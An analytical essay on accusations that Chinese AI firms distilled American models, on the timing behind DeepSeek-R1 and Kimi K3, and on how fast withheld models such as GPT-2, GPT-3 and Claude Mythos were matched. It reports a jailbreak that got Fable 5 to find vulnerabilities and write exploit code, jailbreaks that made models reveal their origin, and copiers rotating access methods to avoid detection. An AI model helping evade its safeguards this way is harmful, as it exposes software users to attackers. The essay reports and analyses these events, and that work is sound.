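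OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security work, some with a teacher model's exact reasoning and others with the summaries that customers see. O'Shei reports that the students given the exact reasoning did better after supervised fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues' result was more favourable to copiers: summaries helped as much as exact reasoning on hard mathematics problems. The difference may lie in the subject or the models. OpenAI's result is a reason to hide the exact reasoning, but it doesn't show how much a copier gains from the summaries.

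### Interested witnesses

The providers compete with the companies they accuse and want laws that would hurt those companies. In its February post, Anthropic argued for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It said that rapid progress by Chinese laboratories doesn't show that the restrictions are failing, because this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and copying on this scale needs advanced chips too. Anthropic's counts show that the companies collected a lot of text, but not how much of their progress came from it. OpenAI used its November post to ask Congress for legislation and stronger export controls, according to 新智元.

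The records may still be accurate even though the companies have an interest in the conclusion. The disclosures also embarrass the companies, since Anthropic had to admit that firms it bans from its service had used it almost 200 million times. In the same summer, two providers separately accused Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning. In September, US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, though some of their evidence may have come from the same providers.

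The accused companies have said little that would help an outsider judge the accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to the Reuters story that Internazionale ran as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US agencies' accusations on September 9 as lacking factual and legal grounds, and described distillation as a common and neutral technique. Anthropic published its longer report a day later, so the ministry was not responding to its details. Anthropic also agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself. The dispute is over fake accounts and false names, which the ministry's description of the technique doesn't address.

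Critics also accuse the providers of hypocrisy, because AI companies trained their models on much of the public internet, mostly without asking the people who wrote it, and now object when others train on those models' output. The Russian security news site SecurityLab made this charge in the headline of a report by Antipov (2026), *Копировать интернет можно, копировать OpenAI нельзя. Moonshot обвинили в массовой дистилляции*, which begins, in translation, "Copying the internet is allowed, copying OpenAI is not".

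Anthropic doesn't answer the charge in its report, but the report contains the material for a reply. Anthropic applies the word "illicit" to covert campaigns that rely on fraud, including stolen payment cards and login details, and produce models without the original's safeguards, and reading a public web page involves none of that. This reply supports Anthropic's objection to the copiers' methods, but a writer whose articles helped to train Claude could still ask why Anthropic's terms should bind DeepSeek when the writer's wishes did not bind Anthropic. Providers have also enforced such terms unevenly. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that academics and small developers in the United States used to worry about the ban on training competing models, but that no provider ever took action against the smaller ones.

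## Did copying make DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3?

The providers' records don't show how much copying improved any particular model, but US officials have linked copying to the strength of two models. One is DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. The other is Moonshot's Kimi K3 from July 2026, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both companies probably collected answers from American models, but it is much less clear that those answers explain how strong R1 and K3 are.

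### DeepSeek-R1

Days after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, but it published none. American companies kept making the accusation without explaining it in detail, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying* points out. OpenAI's February 2026 letter to a House committee cited evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill" leading American models (Defense One, 2026), but attempts in 2026 are poor evidence about R1, which was released a year earlier.

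DeepSeek attributes R1's abilities mostly to reinforcement learning, which an early version, R1-Zero, started without first training on worked examples. The web data used to train its base model, V3, included OpenAI answers, which could have improved R1-Zero's first attempts. But other developers trained on much the same web data, so accidental copying probably isn't the main explanation.

The NSA, CISA and FBI gave a different account in their joint advisory of September 8, 2026. They wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1, and they called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' model development. They listed twelve American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight came out after R1. The table compares the American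 models' public release dates with those of DeepSeek's models, allowing five weeks to collect answers and train on them.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Next version of V3 or R1 at least five weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
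| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't the names of OpenAI products. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

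DeepSeek kept using the names R1 and V3 for later models. It updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until December, so if the agencies meant the whole families, every model on the list could have contributed to some version. They seem to treat MiniMax the same way. They name Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for MiniMax's M2, which came out in October and was followed by M2.1 in December. Even on this reading, the dates the agencies give for DeepSeek don't quite fit, because their period ends in mid-2025, before GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out.

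For the original R1, that leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small version of one of them. None of these writes the long reasoning traces that set R1 apart, and the list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to copy that skill from. The skills that the agencies say DeepSeek copied include legal work, coaching and creative writing, but not mathematics. DeepSeek may well have used GPT-4o's answers to improve R1's prose. That would have broken OpenAI's terms, but it wouldn't explain why R1 was good at competition problems. The agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish, but their published evidence is stronger against the later versions of V3 than against the R1 of January 2025.

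The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) calls this the advisory's sharpest line, because the figure had convinced markets that a leading model could be cheap. The figure is a poor guide to DeepSeek's spending, but mainly because it covers only V3's final training run and not the earlier research. The copied data would add little, since 100 billion tokens, about 15 times R1's fine-tuning set, would cost $2 million at the Gemini price used earlier.

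### Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for this that switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3, but gave no amount or dates.

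Moonshot's defenders replied that there hadn't been enough time. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked that if Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, the company had trained a leading model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, made the same argument seriously, saying that nobody can distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

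But Fable 5 had first launched in June. Anthropic then withdrew it on the government's orders, on June 12 according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), and it returned on July 1. Moonshot released K3 on July 16 (July 17 in Beijing), so it could have collected its first Fable answers 34 to 45 days earlier, depending on Fable's June launch date, although Fable was available for at most 12 days that month.

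Five or six weeks is still too short to train K3 from the beginning, which probably took months. Moonshot must have done most of the pre-training before Fable was public. A late round of fine-tuning is much quicker. Lambert says a fine-tuning set usually has around a million prompts. Anthropic counted an average of 250,000 Moonshot exchanges a day from May to July, and at that rate collecting a million would take four days.

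The training itself could take hours. K3 is divided into 896 "experts", groups of weights of which it uses only 16 at a time, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. That suggests roughly 50 billion active weights, plus whatever parts all tokens share. Suppose that 100 billion are active and that each of the million answers has 5,000 tokens, as in R1's fine-tuning set. At six operations per active weight, one pass through the data takes

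6 × 10¹¹ operations per token × 5 × 10⁹ tokens = 3 × 10²¹ operations

A thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about two hours.

Moonshot therefore had time to put some Fable data into K3, but probably not enough for that data to matter much. Fine-tuning on copied answers normally comes before a long stretch of reinforcement learning, so data that arrived in the last few weeks could have done little to shape that training. Lambert thinks the timing means Fable 5 likely had no effect on K3.

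The argument about Fable also distracts from older models, which Moonshot could have been copying for a year. Anthropic had counted 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges by February 2026, long before Fable was public. The agencies list Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among Moonshot's sources, and Xian's joke doesn't address any of them. But the agencies weren't very careful with their list. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with open weights, and seems to count one of Google's image models twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana.

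On July 21, the day before Kratsios's post, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and that its progress came from original architecture (林, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*). He described a training method that gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens of data as others get out of 40 trillion, and an attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates words to one another) whose training cost rises only tenfold when the text gets ten times longer. Moonshot says such changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2.

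These claims are compatible with the accusation. Better architecture mostly saves computing in pre-training, while copied answers are most useful afterwards, and a company can do both. As reported, Huang's denial also stops short of saying that Moonshot trained on no answers from American models. But 李 reports that Dean Ball, who heads work on "strategic futures" at OpenAI, accepted that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance, even as he attacked the release of its weights. OpenAI wants laws against distillation, so Ball's concession lends some weight to Huang's account. The Trump administration also offered a competing explanation when it accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad, since more computing power would have reduced Moonshot's need to copy.

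China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the US had no actual evidence and that the two models were released only a short time apart. It also complained of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). The last claim has some support. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But K2.5 has open weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to use it.

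### When a model calls itself Claude

Some Chinese models say they are Claude when asked who they are. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences used jailbreaks to get models to reveal a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it.

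A language model's answer about who built it comes from word patterns in its training text. If that text includes many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude, the model may do the same. Lambert thinks this is why the Chinese models call themselves Claude, and that the conversations came from fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning. If so, their use of the name is evidence of copying during fine-tuning, the stage where copying is most useful.

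The name can also come from chatbot conversations that people have posted on the web, or from logs that developers buy from resellers. A customer of a hosted service may be talking to the real Claude, since Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some requests to it. Anyone can rule this out for an open-weight model by running it on their own computer. Even then, the name doesn't show how the developer got the text, how much it used or whether the text helped. A model that never mentions Claude may still have been trained on Claude's output, because a developer can delete the name before training.

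Cheung says the experiment corroborates Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. That goes too far, because a name is not a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern. If the government published a positive watermark test with its error rate, that would be much better evidence.

### How much copying contributes

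The agencies base their "critical core" claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The Center for a New American Security argues that companies wouldn't keep paying for something useless, and it also cites some evidence from China. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that copying is widespread. China also has few firms like Scale AI, which sells training data written by experts, so developers may be getting that data from American models instead.

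All this makes it likely that copying is common and useful, which is a weaker claim than that it is the core of anything.

Kevin Xu, an investor who has visited most of China's leading AI laboratories, agrees about the missing data industry but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes in his newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) that one team tried Chinese data vendors and found their data poor. He thinks independent laboratories copy because they are desperate for good data. But a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking machines, so he expects losing access to American models to be only "a temporary setback". Beren makes a similar argument. American developers pay billions for human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Chinese developers use models instead because that is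 far cheaper.

Later evidence has weakened part of Xu's argument. He expected laboratories inside big technology companies to depend less on copying than independent ones, because they have data from their other businesses. When he wrote, Anthropic hadn't publicly accused any big technology company. It has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi, and its count for Alibaba is more than six times its count for Moonshot. Alibaba may have needed the data less and had more money to collect it, but it clearly kept collecting it despite having data of its own.

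Lambert and Beren see copied answers as a useful start but give reinforcement learning most of the credit. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. A strong model can grade the attempts of the model being trained, and DeepSeek and Zhipu used Claude this way. Lambert replies that such grades are messy, that nobody could afford to use Fable for this, and that what Anthropic had reported amounted to very few samples.

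His point about cost depends on the size of the training run. Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune. Grading 5 million attempts, as many as R1-Zero made, at 1,000 tokens per grade would cost $250,000, plus the cost of the text that Fable reads. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, so it could afford that, but it might not be able to afford a run a hundred times as large, though a cheaper model could do the grading. Lambert's point about few samples is also out of date, because he wrote before Anthropic reported 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks.

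In a podcast quoted by SiliconANGLE, Lambert also argues that if copying were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its answers, and he doesn't expect fine-tuning alone to achieve that. This is a good argument that copying isn't sufficient, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show that Moonshot would have done as well without copying. On present evidence, copying probably saved Moonshot some time and money after pre-training, while most of K3's strength came from Moonshot's own engineering and computing power.

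### Why nobody has measured it

A clean test would train K3 twice, once with the copied answers and once without. The Center for a New American Security explains that outsiders lack what they would need to do this: the company's base model, its private training data and the copied answers, which are scattered across several American hosts. Epoch AI projects that such runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The result could also go out of date quickly, because copiers who once only collected reasoning traces now also use American models to clean data and grade attempts.

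The tester would also have to choose what replaces the copied answers in the second run. With no replacement, the comparison measures how much those answers contributed. With data from paid experts, it measures how much worse off Moonshot would be if it lost access to American models. Copied answers could contribute a lot and still be easy to replace, so the agencies could be right about the first measurement and Xu and Beren about the second.

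Comparing finished models can't settle whether copying made them. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Copying could explain this, if those skills are easier to extract, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on skills that customers pay for. As the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project writes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, "Convergence does not establish causation". On the index it uses, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the two countries' best models grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 that November, while, according to the agencies, the copying continued.

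### What Washington has done

The Trump administration set out its policy in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which Kratsios's office sent to the heads of federal departments on April 23, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memo announced plans to help American companies defend themselves and to hold foreign copiers accountable, but didn't name any companies. Kratsios was more cautious about the benefits of copying than the agencies were in September. Asia Times quotes him as writing that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The joint advisory has since given companies some of the promised help, though it only makes recommendations. According to the advisory, the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, and The Next Web stresses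 that this doesn't mean Beijing directed them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on April 22. The bill would require the State Department to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from closed American models and publish a list of them, according to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). Listed companies could then face sanctions or a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. The committee vote is the bill's last known step. OpenAI was still asking Congress for legislation on November 20, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

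The administration has also threatened to act without a new law. Bessent said in July that the US could sanction Chinese developers if proof of copying emerged. *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (胡, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, says Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List hours after Kratsios's accusation. In September The Next Web still described sanctions as a possible next step, and the government has not announced any against Moonshot over K3.

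The Entity List might not stop the copying. The Center for a New American Security explained in June that the Commerce Department doesn't treat answering requests through an API as an export it controls, so an American host might still be allowed to serve a listed company. The think tank wants the president to issue an emergency order barring American companies from providing AI services to named copiers.

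## What happened when developers held a model back

Even if providers stopped all copying, rivals could still build equally capable models themselves. Since 2019 developers have held back several well-known models. Other developers came close to matching each one within seven months, though not always with a model that anyone could download.

| Model held back | Close match | Who built the match | Delay |
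|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (2019) | OpenGPT-2, downloadable | Two master's students | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Gopher, closed | DeepMind | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B, weights on application | Meta | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | RoseTTAFold, somewhat less accurate | An academic team | 7 months |
| o1 (2024) | R1, downloadable | DeepSeek | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | GPT-5.5, closed | OpenAI | Under a month |

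Five models are too few to establish a typical delay, and these are famous ones. The table wouldn't include a withheld model that nobody matched or that nobody outside the company heard about. Most of the delays are measured from one public announcement to the next, so they don't account for work that a company finished earlier but didn't announce. The cases are more useful for working out what each follower needed.

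### GPT-2 and two students

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. At first it published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce disinformation and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, reaching 774 million weights by August.

That month two master's students at Brown University published a full-sized replica of GPT-2, almost three months before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how the students did it without prior experience in language modelling. The students took the code of Grover, a similar model that other researchers had built to study machine-written fake news, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had kept its training text private, so they recreated it by collecting web pages that Reddit users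 had linked to and voted up. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned the text, and OpenAI's researchers didn't answer their questions. The replica still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test sets.

Training the GPT-2 replica took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that if two novices could do it, many other people could too.

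A computer science undergraduate in Munich had also been working on a replica. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He eventually decided not to publish, but that made little difference once the Brown students had published their replica.

Replicating GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, trained an equally capable model in three hours for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The earlier calculation of lags assumed that better methods alone cut the necessary computing threefold a year. GPT-2's cost fell more slowly than that even though chips also improved, which would suggest longer lags, but one person's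 project is a weak basis for a general rate.

### GPT-3 and the price of computing

GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, with 175 billion weights, and students couldn't replicate it on donated computing power. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 but kept the weights private. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traces how similar models then appeared elsewhere.

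DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. It announced Gopher a year later but did not release the weights. The first comparable model whose weights outsiders could get was Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months after the paper. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the model did about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which only just met Cottier's standard for a replica. In November 2022, two and a half years after the paper, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download.

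So the delay was seven months for a rich rival and several times longer for everyone else.

Cottier estimates these costs for OpenAI and Meta:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
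| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges in brackets are his 90 per cent confidence intervals. Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Meta could benefit from the newer chips without OpenAI's permission or its answers.

The biggest obstacle to matching GPT-3 was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of experienced staff. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but got only as far as a model with 20 billion weights, trained with less than a third of the computing used for GPT-3. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly produced a model like GPT-3 on its own in the two years after the GPT-3 paper.

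Two leading laboratories, Google and DeepMind, already had the computing power, engineers and data, but hadn't fully appreciated how useful a much larger language model would be. DeepMind was paying more attention to the idea and moved first. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with its PaLM model. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier work on how performance grows with size, another six months would have passed before anyone else made the discovery (his range is one to 18 months).

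If that is right, OpenAI could have slowed its strongest rivals more by staying quiet about the model than by withholding its weights. It held the paper back for about four months, partly to delay wide access to such a powerful model. DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine months. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much.

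### Reasoning models and protein folding

OpenAI revealed much less about o1, its first reasoning model, which it previewed in September 2024. It hid the model's reasoning traces and didn't publish the training recipe. It did announce that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and did better when it spent longer on a problem.

Several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of the preview of o1, and Epoch AI notes that some used several times less computing for training than o1 did. DeepSeek's R1 arrived four months after the preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing to train as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek published both the weights and an account of its method, so other developers no longer had to work it out themselves.

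DeepSeek's R1 is probably the best evidence that hiding a model's reasoning doesn't prevent replication. DeepSeek had few reasoning traces from OpenAI's o1 to copy and relied mostly on reinforcement learning, though OpenAI answers that ended up in its web data may have helped a little.

Public release dates may make the method behind o1 look slower to spread than it was. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic didn't sell a reasoning model until Claude 3.7 in February 2025, five months after the announcement. If the rumour is true, it spent most of that time turning a known method into a product. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its head start was also longer than the public dates indicate.

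Academics got part of the way to matching Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 when they knew only the broad outline of its design, not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. They trained their model, RoseTTAFold, for four weeks on 64 chips, using about half as much computing as AlphaFold 2. On a standard measure of accuracy, it scored 80.3 per cent, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published the missing details the same day RoseTTAFold came out, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to close the gap.

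### What spreads without any outputs

None of these followers needed a large collection of the original model's answers. The most basic thing they learned was that the task was possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did. A laboratory that knows an approach has worked can put far more people and chips into it than it would into an untested idea. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of sponsored computing and free training software. A developer can hardly avoid this kind of spread, because it can't sell a new ability without telling people about it.

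Published research also helps developers match a model, though some papers help much more than others. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing all of GPT-3's training settings saved a developer trying to match the model about 8 per cent of the computing. Later DeepMind research on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds. Keeping a model's details secret therefore protects it less when other companies publish better general methods.

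The knowledge people take with them when they change jobs is harder to measure. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, while others have left universities for the largest laboratories, so the leaders gain too. Epoch AI doubts that the exchange of ideas and staff could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. It cites economic research in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 per cent when others working on similar technology spent 10 per cent more on research. Epoch AI concedes that market value isn't directly comparable to computing power. Cottier's study covers publication and replication but leaves out leaks and espionage, and none of the cases shows what a single departing researcher was worth.

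It is also hard to separate these causes cleanly in the cases we have. By the time Meta trained OPT-175B, chips were better, the GPT-3 paper was out, and free software for training large models existed. Secrecy doesn't explain the differences between the delays very well either. OpenAI published far more about GPT-3 than about o1, yet an openly available equivalent appeared much sooner for o1. By 2024 more companies could afford the computing, and the industry was watching OpenAI closely. The GPT-3 case may therefore be a poor guide to how long a secret would last today.

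### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model to nearly 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, and later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

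The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's handling of the model with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Both companies publicized a model's dangers while holding it back, but OpenAI was mostly guessing about future misuse, whereas Anthropic had a long list of real flaws for its partners to fix.

Outside tests also supported Anthropic's account of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A newer version of the model was later the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

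But Anthropic wasn't the only developer with such a model for long. AISI dates both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to April 2026, and counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. According to Epoch AI, sceptics of Anthropic's claims point out that the two models were roughly level on a range of hacking benchmarks. They may not have been equal at everything, but OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 much more widely, with safeguards.

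OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement, because training takes months. Both companies had been working towards the same ability at the same time. Cottier found little sign of such parallel discovery with GPT-3, when few laboratories were trying to build similar models. Now that several well-funded companies are pursuing the same skills, a company that holds back its model can keep that model away from attackers, but the ability may still spread.

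The sceptics add that GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. But this doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger, OpenAI's safeguards worked, or defenders had fixed enough of the worst flaws. In any case, Anthropic's partners had a head start on finding flaws, and they could use it whatever OpenAI released.

In June Anthropic switched to restricting one skill, hacking, while selling the model's other abilities to everyone. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it.

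Chinese developers were also aiming for that standard. That month the head of Z.ai told Elon Musk that the company's GLM models would be "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026). By the end of September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, which would make the delay less than six months.

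### The June 2026 withdrawal

Three days after Fable 5 came out, a US government order showed that a hosted model can be switched off for everyone. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

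The government was worried about a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. 赵 reports in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, an article in the Chinese financial press, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models in his letter to Anthropic.

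Anthropic thought this was a misunderstanding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the order took a product away from customers without keeping the reported ability from anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Amazon took part in reviewing the evidence.

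The order could work only because the weights were private, since no government can recall copies already downloaded. Private weights also made the repair quick. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for everyone the next day.

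Some customers tried other models in the meantime. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, uses data from the routing service OpenRouter to argue that Anthropic lost business to Z.ai. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 per cent two weeks later, while Z.ai's supposedly rose from nothing to 6.7 per cent.

The effect looks smaller in the post's own numbers. The post leaves out an older Z.ai model that already handled about 63 billion tokens a day, roughly 2 per cent of the total. It also measures Anthropic's loss starting from an unusually good week. Compared with the week before Fable came out, Anthropic's share was down by only 1.5 percentage points, and its traffic had grown from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. Z.ai had also just released a new model at a tenth of Fable's price, which would have attracted customers anyway.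 Epoch AI points out that most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter.

That new model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai announced on June 16 and published with open weights a day later. 赵 reports that it scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, just behind Claude Opus 4.8's 75.1 and ahead of GPT-5.5's 72.6. On the hardest programming test in the comparison, it got only half Opus 4.8's score. Z.ai must have done most of the training before the order, so Fable's absence could bring it customers and attention but can't explain how good the model was.

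The withdrawal may have hindered copiers for a while, since nobody could collect answers from the model once it was switched off. Moonshot, for example, had only about three days with Fable in June before access stopped.

The same control made Anthropic a less dependable supplier for its customers. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that the suspension raised concerns about relying on American AI. A business that builds its product on a hosted model can lose access to that model in an afternoon because of a dispute it has no part in. Frequent withdrawals could push customers towards open-weight models, even somewhat less capable ones.

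*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The request didn't hold OpenAI back for long. By July 12, Willison (2026) considered GPT-5.6 Sol clearly in the same class as Fable and Mythos, and thought the competition was one reason Anthropic kept extending Fable's place in its subscription plans. Fable had then been out for less than five weeks, and customers had been unable to use it for more than half of that time.

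## The measured gap between closed and downloadable models

The last section covered a handful of famous withheld models. Several organisations now measure the gap between closed and open-weight models more regularly, and most of their 2026 estimates fall between two and eight months. The estimates differ because the organisations tested different models and skills and counted the months in different ways.

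### Turning test scores into months

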